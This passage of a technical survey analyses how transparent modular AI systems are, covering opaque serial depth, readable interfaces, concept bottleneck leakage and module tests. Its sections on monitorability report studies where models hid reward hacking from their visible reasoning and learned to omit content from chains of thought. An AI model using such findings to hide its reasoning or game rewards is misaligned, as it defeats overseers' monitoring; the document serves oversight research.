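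### Depth in existing designs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight language models from Google. T is the number of tokens in the context.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound | Upper bound at maximum context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
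| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

These figures are for one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token. Nearly all the depth comes from the layers. In the 27B model, 52 layers attend only to a window of recent tokens and take 185 steps each, while the other ten attend to the whole context and take 199 each. Converting the input token into activations and the final activations into a new token adds only 52 steps. Doubling the context length would add only 20 steps to a total of more than 11,000.

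The hand calculations can take several hours for a new architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates bounds in seconds, but they are about 28% higher because the program follows the code as written and misses some shortcuts. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values. This lets several operations merge into one and gives a bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, compared with 5,728 from the program. An observer should therefore compare two systems only with the same method, and should pay more attention to the ratio of their bounds than to either number.

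Sheffield and colleagues give a rough formula for a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers per activation and a context of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean rounding up. For a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation, such as Llama-3.1-70B, a context of 131,072 tokens gives a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880 steps. Doubling the width of the layers would add only 320 steps, while doubling the number of layers would double the depth.

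Some of these steps clearly have little to do with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, repeatedly rescales small sets of 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 steps across its 61 layers. The rescaling uses no learned parameters, so it can hardly contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues consider the model's high score a flaw in their definition.

The differences are far larger when a design removes the text between passes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how the bound grows for several designs, ignoring constant factors. D is the number of values in an activation, and K is the number of reasoning steps.

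| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer with latent chain of thought | K × L(log T + log D) |
| Model with opaque memory that it can read and rewrite | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent network carries an activation forward from each token to the next, so a hidden path can run the length of the text. There are exceptions, such as Mamba. Engineers usually run this recurrent language model one token at a time, but an equivalent calculation can process the tokens in parallel, so Sheffield and colleagues count it as only moderately deeper than a transformer. With a latent chain of thought, a model feeds its final activations back into its first layer instead of writing a token, and a thousand such steps make the system about a thousand times as deep.

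The result for opaque memory matters most for agent teams. If agents share a store of activations, one agent can read an entry, process it and write back its output for another to process further. The hidden path grows with every cycle. A shared file of notes in ordinary language doesn't have this effect, because every hidden path ends at the notes.

Mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their program on a mixture-of-experts design with 91 billion parameters, of which about 11 billion are active for each token. The bound on depth was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But the design also has fewer layers, 28 compared with 48, which would account for about two-thirds of the gap if depth were proportional to the number of layers.

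The difference in layers is only partly a confounder, because experts let designers add parameters without adding layers. A token's selected experts work in parallel, so using more of them barely lengthens the path. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models grows roughly with the fourth root of active parameters. On that trend, a dense model with 64 billion parameters would be about 1.7 times as deep as a mixture-of-experts model with the same total but only 8 billion active.

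Individual models can depart from the trend. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) used the same program on the newer Gemma 4 family and reported upper bounds on depth of 21,235 for the 26B mixture-of-experts model but only 13,750 for the dense 31B model. Because these are upper bounds, some of the gap may reflect how well the program handles each model's code. When a mixture-of-experts model does have lower depth, it is because its path is short, and the messages between its experts are no easier to read.

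### Passing text and passing activations

The bound for a pipeline of two Gemma 3 27B models, each making one forward pass, depends on what the first model passes to the second. If it passes a token of text, every hidden path through the first model ends at that token, and the second model starts a new one. Each path has a bound of 11,662, so the bound for the pipeline is also 11,662. If the first model instead feeds its final activations into the second model's first layer, the longest hidden path runs through both, and the bound rises to about 2 × 11,662 = 23,324. (A more careful count would subtract 52, because the pipeline no longer converts activations into a token and back between the models.) With ten models in a row, the bound would be 11,662 for text and about 116,620 for activations.

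A single Gemma 3 27B that writes a token, reads it back and writes another has the same depth as the pair connected by text. The readable bottleneck keeps the depth low, and a model that writes a chain of thought has one at every token. Sheffield and colleagues apply the same rule to agents, so a team that communicates in text is only as deep as its deepest single forward pass, however many messages its members exchange. On this measure, an agent team has no advantage over one model that reasons in text. It can easily do worse if its members exchange activations, which some designers prefer because it saves tokens and may improve accuracy.

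Dividing a model reduces its depth if the division adds a readable point. Suppose engineers replaced the 62-layer Gemma model with two 31-layer modules and had the first write text for the second. The bound for each would be about 5,857. But a smaller undivided model that writes more would give nearly the same result, since Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers and a bound of 6,206. With either design, any computation that needs many more than about 30 layers has to pass through text.

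Low depth also doesn't guarantee that the messages are readable. Suppose the second model in the pipeline reads the first model's key-value cache, with each layer reading only the entries from the same layer of the first model, as happens when a transformer attends to its own earlier tokens. A path that leaves the first model at layer 20 enters the second at layer 20, so it passes through at most 62 layers in total. The bound stays at about 11,662, even though the second model has received thousands of numbers that nobody can read.

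Sheffield and colleagues describe a related gap in their measure. If a team's models already reason at length in activations, switching their messages from text to activations may not raise the depth much, even though it connects much more computation with no text in between. They suggest also tracking the largest amount of computation that any group of models performs without a readable point. An observer of a large agent team probably needs both numbers, because depth measures the length of the hidden computation but not its breadth.

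### Which states count as readable

All of these figures depend on which nodes the observer marks as readable, and "readable" has no agreed technical definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people or other models can answer questions about the system's reasoning from a node's contents. They also suggest considering what the node's training rewarded. If it mainly rewarded imitating human writing, the words probably mean what they appear to mean, but this becomes less likely with more training for other purposes.

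They also describe a test for doubtful cases, in which researchers replace the text at the node with a paraphrase and check whether the system still performs as well. If it does worse, it may have been relying on information that a human reader would miss. Unfamiliar wording alone can also reduce performance, so researchers may first need to fine-tune the model lightly on paraphrased text.

This judgement can greatly change the bound. For example, DiffusionGemma, a Google language model, drafts a block of text all at once, then revises the whole draft in up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends likely tokens. If the vectors are judged opaque, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model.

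Engels and colleagues then restricted the vectors so that they could distinguish only tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks. Most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one, or at a word with a similar meaning. If this evidence is enough to call the vectors readable, the bound falls by a factor of 26 to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

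Even when each of a system's intermediate states is readable, the reasoning that connects them can be obscure. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence, but to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs it wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers and only then replaced it. Someone who saw only the finished text would miss the 3 that the later numbers depended on. The researchers distinguish variable transparency, which is understanding the individual states, from algorithmic transparency, which is being able to reconstruct the process from them. A complete log of messages between modules may provide variable transparency without algorithmic transparency.

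Sheffield and colleagues set a stricter standard, designed for engineers to apply before they train a system. The model must begin by training on material that people understand, such as prose, code, structured records or images, and the node must at first produce such material. Its outputs must stay within that vocabulary, so designers cannot add new symbols or replace tokens with vectors. They also cannot train the model to use the tokens as a code for another kind of data.

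By this standard, DiffusionGemma's vectors are opaque, despite the evidence that Engels and colleagues collected. The standard also treats weighted blends of tokens in a chain of thought as opaque, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call them interpretable if the model's training had not changed. This stricter rule prevents a developer from getting an exemption with a favourable test on a small model and then scaling up the design. However, it may classify a state as opaque even when researchers have found a reliable way to read it.

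Text alone doesn't satisfy the standard either. Suppose two modules communicate through a natural-language autoencoder, which turns activations into text and back. If the reconstruction is nearly perfect, engineers could pass the activations directly and the system would behave in much the same way. The text would only carry the activations, and Sheffield and colleagues count it as opaque because training rewards the autoencoder for encoding them in it.

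For modular systems, the most important condition is that no gradient may pass back through the node. Gradients are the signals backpropagation uses to adjust weights. When a language model writes a token, it picks one from a list, and standard training doesn't send gradients back through that choice. If the message is a vector instead, gradients can pass from the receiver to the sender, and training can adjust the message in tiny ways that help the receiver but mean nothing to a person.

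A voice assistant's transcription module might send the next module a probability for each possible word instead of a finished transcript, which lets engineers train the two modules together. The probabilities might at first express uncertainty about what the user said, but after joint training, a 3% probability for "Thursday" could indicate that the user sounded impatient. An engineer reading the log would still see an ordinary list of words and probabilities.

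Under the stricter standard, modules trained together end to end count as a single opaque stretch, and their depths add up. Three modules in sequence with depths of 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 would have a combined depth of about 10,000. If they exchanged text and no gradient passed between them, the depth would be 5,000, the depth of the deepest module. Training a modular system end to end can therefore remove its readable points, even if its modules and interfaces keep their names.

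Engineers can still use reinforcement learning to improve the whole pipeline without breaking the gradient condition. The sender writes complete messages, and training makes the ones that led to good results more likely. Sheffield and colleagues allow this because the model mostly keeps writing messages like those it learned to write in its original training. Allowing it is reasonable but permissive, because enough reinforcement learning could still make the messages misleading or hard to follow without changing the depth.

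### What systems leave out of the text

Depth limits how much a system can compute without writing, but a low depth is no evidence that what the system does write faithfully reflects its computation. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this, and their standard counts even a garbled chain of thought as readable if ordinary training garbled it.

A model's visible reasoning can become less informative without any change in the model's calculated depth. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results of a Google experiment from the company's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's visible reasoning, the model learned to exploit flaws in how its work was scored, which researchers call reward hacking. The share of these hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run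 without that pressure, the model mentioned its hacks about as often throughout. Training of this kind changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so a depth calculation would have given the same figure before and after.

Depth also sets only an upper limit on the computation hidden between readable points, and better models can do more within that limit. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

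One of these properties is the need to write. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models in the tests, the limit was about 6 minutes. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Student time doesn't measure serial steps, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but greater depth seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

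OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) points to another cause, the base model's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text more accurately. Models reasoned better without writing when their base model had lower perplexity, and some changes of architecture had a similar effect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. This creates a conflict for developers, because lower perplexity is one of the main things they want from a larger training run. Replacing a module with a better model of the same depth could therefore make the pipeline harder to observe.

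Models are also gaining control over their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described the lack of such control as reassuring. By December, recent models in AISI's tests were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the tests don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control. The study treats control and unwritten reasoning as imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would perform.

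Written reasoning is still valuable. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that monitors with access to the chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only a model's actions, and that longer chains were typically easier to monitor. They also argue that for most practical purposes an observer doesn't need to establish faithfulness if the text lets them detect what they care about, such as whether an action will cause harm. For example, a planning module's message can omit most of its reasoning and still reveal an instruction to delete a customer database.

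The strongest reason to trust written reasoning applies only when the model needs that reasoning to do the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models struggled to evade a monitor while still performing well, on tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought. A module in a pipeline may have a much easier job because the designers have divided the task into small parts. If it can finish its part in a single forward pass, its message can contain only the result. Before relying on messages between modules, an observer should therefore test how well each module performs when it may write only its answer. If accuracy barely drops, the module doesn't need to write down its reasoning, and the observer needs other evidence of how it reached its result.

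## Testing whether each module does what its label says

Comparing a module's output with its label can provide some of that evidence. A label such as "finds the dogs" implies a correct output for any photograph, so a person can work out that output by hand and check whether the module produces it. Until 2020, most people who built networks from labelled modules had only judged a few examples by eye.

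### Neural module networks

A neural module network answers a question by assembling small trained networks into a program. A parser reads the question and chooses the modules, and an executor runs them on a picture or a passage of text. For the sentence "all the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The find module should pick out every dog, filter should keep only the black ones, and count should return the number of dogs in each group. If a photograph shows a black dog and a brown one, the counts are 2 and 1, so the sentence is false. Anyone who can see the program and each module's output appears to have a complete explanation of the answer.

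However, training usually rewards only the final answer, and a network can often reach it without each module doing what its label says. For example, the shorter program count(filter[black](find[dogs])) counts black dogs. If find selects only the black dogs and filter passes them on unchanged, the count is still right. But an engineer who inspects find will think it has missed the brown dogs, and one who replaces filter with a better version will see no improvement.

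Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured how closely modules keep to their labels. Annotators marked the output each module should produce for 536 examples from NLVR2, where a model decides whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs, and 215 from DROP, where it answers questions about a passage. The researchers call agreement with these annotations module-wise faithfulness. This is narrower than faithfulness in general, because it doesn't test whether later modules use the output. The researchers also supplied the correct program for each example so that the parser's mistakes would not count against the modules.

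In the NLVR2 networks, an object detector proposes boxes around parts of the photographs, and each module gives every box a probability of belonging in its output. A box counts as selected if its probability is above 0.5. It counts as correct if the area it shares with an annotated box is more than half the area the two cover together. Precision is the fraction of selected boxes that are correct, and recall is the fraction of annotated boxes that the module found. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The highest possible average F1 score was 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposed no suitable box.

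| Network | Accuracy on NLVR2 | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, a transformer without modules | 71.7% | not applicable |
| Modules with a flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules with a counter that only adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modules with a small counter that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small counter, words isolated from their context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
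| Small counter, find and filter pretrained on labelled objects | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Small counter with both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The network with the flexible counter nearly matched the transformer's accuracy, but its faithfulness was only 0.11. In one case it correctly counted three objects even though the find module had given meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes. It was the most accurate of the modular networks, yet its intermediate outputs were the least informative. The best combination of remedies lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and raised faithfulness to 0.47. That is a large gain, but the score is still only about half the ceiling, so an engineer couldn't rely on these outputs to locate a particular mistake.

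### Why modules depart from their labels

The flexible counter did badly because it could do other modules' jobs. Besides the probabilities from find or filter, it received the visual features of the boxes, so it could learn to recognise the dogs itself, and training then did little to improve find. The simplest alternative adds up the probabilities. It has no adjustable weights, so training can correct a wrong total only by changing the modules before it. But twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object, and several overlapping boxes around the same dog count as several dogs. The small counter learns to ignore such boxes. It has fewer than 300 adjustable weights and never receives the visual features.

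Information can also reach a module through the words in its instructions. Language models compute each word's vector from the whole sentence, so the vector for "car" in "red car" may already indicate that the car is red. A find module that receives this vector can learn to find only red cars, leaving nothing for the filter module to remove. In one photograph, find[llamas] selected none of the llamas, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and the module was searching for llamas that were eating. When Subramanian and colleagues blanked out the other words before computing the vector, the module selected the right boxes.

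A program may also lack a module it needs. To find the longest touchdown in a report of an American football game, the find module should find all the touchdowns and another module should pick the longest. Without the second module, the find module has to do both jobs. On DROP, the researchers scored each module by summing the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each correct phrase, so lower scores are better. A network without modules for sorting and comparing scored 8.4, compared with 6.5 for the best network that had them.

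Another module used on DROP, extract-answer, let the network skip the program and take an answer directly from the passage. Among networks trained without example programs, removing this module improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the F1 score for final answers from 63.5 to 60.8. The module was useful because some questions required reasoning that no available module could perform.

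Training on the final answer alone gives only an indirect signal about the intermediate ones. For DROP, Subramanian and colleagues used simple rules to work out the numbers and dates that two of the modules should identify, and trained those modules on them. The overall faithfulness score improved from 11.2 to 6.5 with no loss in answer quality. The find module's score improved from 13.7 to 7.6, even though it had no extra labels of its own. Engineers may therefore not need to label the outputs of every module.

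The evidence is mixed on whether networks with more faithful modules perform better on unfamiliar questions. The extra training for modules raised the F1 score for answers from 32.3 to 78.3 when networks were trained on DROP questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums. On NLVR2, however, three tests with longer programs or new combinations of modules showed no benefit, and the least faithful network tended to do best. Good performance on new combinations is therefore weak evidence that modules do what their labels say.

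Failure on new combinations is more informative. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021) reviews experiments on Tensor-NMN, a module network that answers questions about pictures of simple 3D shapes. The network failed on questions that combined familiar operations in new ways, even when it received the correct programs. This rules out parser errors, so the modules probably worked as intended only in the arrangements used in training. Testing modules in new arrangements takes little work because nobody has to annotate their outputs. A later network, Vector-NMN, answered nearly all of the same questions correctly. Its designers had suspected that smaller messages between modules would help, but Berlot-Attwell points out that the two networks also differ in other ways, such as whether the modules share weights.

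The surest way to make modules do what their labels say is to write most of them by hand instead of training them. In the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, another system in the review, programmers write most of the operations, and the system mainly learns to recognize objects' properties. A hand-written counting module cannot learn to do anything else. However, programmers have to write new code for every operation the system lacks.

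### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has two modules. The first predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and the second uses only those concepts to predict the answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, and another that identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can correct that value, and the second module recomputes the grade.

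In the bird model, the second module is a single linear layer, which is too simple to do the first module's job. The danger is instead that the first module does part of the second one's job and passes the result along inside the concept scores. Researchers call this leakage. How easily it happens depends on the training:

- In independent training, the second module learns from the true concepts, and the first learns separately to predict them.
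- In sequential training, the first module learns to predict the concepts, and the second then learns from those predictions.
- In joint training, both modules learn at once by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

| Training | Errors in species | Errors in concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
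| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, concepts read with probes | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Joint training produced the fewest errors of both kinds, but some of the improvement from 24% to 20% may have come from leakage, which can't be detected from either column of the table. Of the three ways to build the bottleneck, only joint training lets the species loss change the concept scores, because gradients pass from the second module back into the first. Koh and colleagues also gave the concepts little weight for the birds, setting λ at only 0.01.

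Leakage can occur even when every concept prediction is correct. Suppose there are four species and one concept, black wings. Crows and blackbirds have black wings, but doves and swans do not. The first module gives crows a score of 0.83, blackbirds 0.97, doves 0.12 and swans 0.03. If scores above 0.5 count as "black wings", every prediction is correct. The true concept would only narrow the four species down to two, but each score identifies a single species, so the second module can learn that 0.83 means "crow". A reader who sees 0.83 will assume that the model is fairly sure the wings are black. If they correctly confirm this by changing the score to 1, the second module will probably change its answer from "crow", which was right, to "blackbird".

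Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this effect with a score for each concept i,

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the predicted concept, cᵢ is its true value and y is the answer. H(y) is the number of bits needed to identify the answer, and I is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In the bird example, identifying the species takes 2 bits. The score reveals both and the true concept reveals one, so the leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The researchers then average over all the concepts. A companion score measures how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other beyond what their true values do.

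Parisini and colleagues compared two models that seemed equally readable judging by accuracy alone. Both were trained on images of 3D shapes and had concept accuracy and task accuracy of 1.000. They differed only in λ, which was 0.1 in one and 0.01 in the other. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model with λ = 0.1 performed as well as a second module trained on true concepts from the start, but the model with λ = 0.01 fell 67 percentage points short.

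A low λ is one of four causes of leakage that Parisini and colleagues identify. Another is a format with room for extra information, since unbounded scores leak more than probabilities. Leakage also increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed some of the concepts needed for the task, and in 7 of 9 when the second module was too simple for the relationship between concepts and answer. Making each module as simple as possible is therefore not a safe rule, even though the problem in the dog example was an overly powerful counter that took over the find module's work. Before building a bottleneck, designers can train several candidates for the second module on the true concepts to check whether the concepts are sufficient and how complex the module has to be.

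A hard bottleneck rules out leakage through the scores by using independent training and rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it on, whereas a soft bottleneck passes on the scores themselves. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared several models of both kinds and found almost no leakage in the hard ones. On the bird dataset, the hard models were about as accurate as the soft ones, identifying 72% to 73% of species compared with 70% to 74%.

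On PartImageNet, where a model identifies 158 kinds of object from 40 visible parts, the hard models were right only 9% to 10% of the time and the soft ones 71% to 75%. A predictor trained on the true parts reached only about 12%, so most of the soft models' accuracy must have come from information that the parts list does not contain. Yet the soft models predicted the parts with 98% to 99% accuracy, so a reader would see an almost perfect list of parts and very little of the basis for the answer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) draws on a distinction between sufficiency, where a representation retains all the information about a concept, and minimality, where it contains nothing else; concept accuracy is evidence only of sufficiency.

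A low leakage score can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average CTL scores of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs with richer representations of concepts, and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's score is so low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

CTL also examines one concept at a time, so it can miss information spread across many. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows that a long list of continuous concept scores can support accurate answers even when the scores don't measure the concepts they are named after. Suppose a network represents each image with d numbers, and a linear layer could separate the classes using those numbers. If designers replace the concept scores with random combinations of the d numbers, the classes will very probably remain separable as long as the number of combinations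 grows in proportion to d.

Even a hard bottleneck may base its concepts on the wrong evidence. Alshami and colleagues used attribution maps, which estimate how much each area of an image raised a concept's score, and measured the share of attribution that fell inside the correct area. For hard models, the share was around 40% for birds, 16% for PartImageNet and 5% for another dataset of object parts. The results vary with the attribution method, but no method the researchers tried averaged above 23% on PartImageNet or 10% on the other parts dataset. They also tested the bird models on synthetic images in which one attribute was abnormal for the species. The models detected the substituted attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which is below chance.

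Alshami and colleagues think the models may have memorised a list of attributes for each species. The way researchers prepare the bird dataset can encourage this. Koh and colleagues, for example, used majority votes to give all birds of a species the same attributes. A first module could then score very well by recognising a crow and outputting the standard list for crows, which the second module would turn back into "crow". The module labelled "concepts" would then be identifying species, and tests on ordinary photographs would probably not reveal this.

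*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is not necessarily a fault, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete and a model restricted to them will often be too inaccurate to use. In one experiment, a model with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled activations identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model with only the concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting the first model's concepts still improved its answers, but this depended on adding a term to its training loss, which was the task loss computed with all the concepts set to their true values. Without that term, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

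Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs that mattered most to the second module for each species. On average, the leaky and non-leaky models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the non-leaky model. This is good evidence that the leaky model used the concepts in much the same way, and a strong argument for leakage when the aim is a model that people can correct.

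Where the extra information goes matters more to an observer. The 500 unlabelled activations are opaque, but the observer knows they exist and can switch them off to see how much the answer depends on them. If the same information is hidden in a concept score of 0.83, the score still looks readable, but its meaning has changed. If a task needs more than the named concepts, it is probably better to give the extra information its own channel and restrict the concept scores to 0 or 1.

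### Separate structure and separate functions

Designers can also limit the connections between modules and let training give each module a function. Béna and Goodman's toy networks specialised sharply only when almost no connections remained. In an earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), each module had 100 neurons, and two of the three measures of specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections (about 100 in each direction) remained.

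To find out whether a module had identified a digit, the researchers considered using a probe, which meant retraining the layer that reads the module's activations. But the probe gave excellent results even when the module's internal connections were random and untrained, because the activations still contained most of the image. The researchers therefore added a layer of only five neurons, which could hold the identity of the digit but little else about the image. An engineer who uses a probe to confirm a module's label should run the same probe on an untrained copy of the module.

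The later version adds that scarcity encourages specialisation. When both modules saw both digits, specialisation depended most on the number of neurons in each module, and it occurred when neither module had enough to recognise both digits alone. Specialisation also changed as the network processed an input and information passed between the modules, so a module may match its label at one step but not at a later one.

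Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, studied how training divides work among modules when the correct division is known. They trained about 20,000 small models on artificial tasks, each made up of several rules. In the simplest tasks, each example consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label identifying the rule that applies, where rule r is y = αᵣx₁ + βᵣx₂. There were as many modules as rules, so ideally each module would handle one rule. One of their measures, collapse, is 1 − R × p, where R is the number of modules and p is the share of the work done by the least used module. Collapse is 1 if a module does nothing, and 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8 if four modules do 40%, 30%, 25% and 5% of the work.

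Networks usually performed best when the researchers assigned one rule to each module, but training alone did not produce this division. Some modules did little, others handled several rules, and both problems got worse as the number of rules rose from 2 to 32. Making the choice of module depend only on the rule's label helped a little. The modular networks still outperformed monolithic ones, but often by a small margin. Mittal and colleagues therefore show that better performance from a modular network is not evidence that its modules have specialised.

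Stronger pressure during training can produce clearly specialised modules, at least in very small networks. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to move around a grid. They gave every neuron a position and penalised longer connections more heavily. Groups of neurons formed that appeared to control movement along different axes, and the researchers tested this by disabling them. Disabling one group reduced forward and backward moves by 83%, and disabling a group in another network reduced up and down moves by 95%. With a weaker penalty, disabling one group reduced its moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced its moves by only 42%. By the time modules emerged, success rates had fallen by about 12% in two of the three environments and by less than 1% in the third.

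### A test procedure

These experiments suggest a way to test any modular system, such as a voice assistant that books tables.

People annotate a random sample of cases with what each module should produce, without seeing its actual output. If two annotators often disagree, the label is too vague to test. A few hundred cases can be enough. For a module that is right 90% of the time, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 215 cases and about 2.5 with 536. Rare cases need their own sample. In the best of Subramanian and colleagues' visual networks, finding dogs scored 0.71 and finding safety pins scored 0.05, a difference that an average would hide.

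Testers should score each module separately, first on correct inputs, so that mistakes made earlier in the system don't lower its score, and then on the inputs it normally receives. A large gap between the two scores means that the module depends heavily on the quality of its inputs. The module should also score higher than a simple guess based on the user's original request.

One test is to replace a module's output with the correct value and run the rest of the system. If the final answers get worse, later modules were probably relying on something in the original output other than its stated meaning, which is called leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this test by comparing a model's accuracy on its own concepts with its accuracy on the true ones. Parisini and colleagues warn that although a drop in accuracy is a reliable sign of leakage, a model can respond well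 to corrections and still leak. Substituting a value that would be correct in a different case also helps. If the tester changes "Tuesday" to "Friday" in the transcript, the booking should move to Friday and nothing else should change.

One way to test a module's label is to disable the module. The tester should first write down which tasks ought to fail and which ought to keep working. The result depends on how the module is disabled. In one of Soligo and colleagues' networks, disabling a module reduced the success rate by an average of 36%, but reversing the sign of its weights reduced it by 73%, because the agent then moved the wrong way instead of moving less. A gentler method is to replace the module's output with its output from an unrelated case, so that the next module still receives a familiar kind of input. If performance barely changes, the module may be redundant, or other modules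 may have taken over its job.

To check for bypasses, the tester lists everything each module receives, including shared memory and vectors computed from the whole input. They then hold one module's output fixed and change the original input. For example, they can keep the transcript but swap the recording for one in a different voice. If the booking changes, information about the voice is reaching the booking module by a route other than the transcript. Researchers can also scramble the concepts in a bottleneck model so that their names no longer mean anything. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, accuracy should then fall to chance, which is 10% for a task with ten classes, and anything higher is leakage. A bypass may have a good reason, such as passing on a speaker's tone of voice, but then it needs its own log.

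Passing all five tests shows that a module does its stated job on cases like those in the sample, though it may also have capabilities that its label doesn't cover. The result applies only to the current weights. If engineers later train several modules together, they need to repeat the tests, because the pressures that made `find` select only the black dogs can return.

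## Reading the experts in a mixture-of-experts model

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model usually have no labels describing their functions, so testers have nothing to check them against. An observer has to work out what an expert does before testing it, and researchers disagree about whether most experts have a single function.

### How the router selects experts

In these models, a set of small networks replaces the single feed-forward network in most or all of a transformer's layers. For each token, the layer computes

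y = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x)

where x is the token's list of activations, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight given to that output. A router sets the weights. It multiplies x by a matrix to get one score for each expert, keeps the highest few scores, and typically converts them into weights that add up to 1. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the model keeps two. The first gets a weight of e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73, and the second gets 0.27. The other two get zero, so the model doesn't run them.

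Routing sparsity is the number of active experts divided by the total number of experts in the layer, so a lower figure means sparser routing. It is 2/8 = 0.25 for Mixtral-8x7B, 8/64 = 0.125 for OLMoE-1B-7B and 8/128, or about 0.06, for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Without correction, routers tend to send nearly all tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add a training penalty for uneven use.

Recording the router's choices is easy. OLMoE processes each token with 8 experts in each of its 16 layers, so an engineer can log 128 expert numbers per token. But "expert 17 in layer 15" has no meaning until someone finds out what that expert does. The experts also don't send each other private messages that an observer could intercept. Each adds its output to the same running list of activations, which all later layers read.

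### Why sparse routing might reduce superposition

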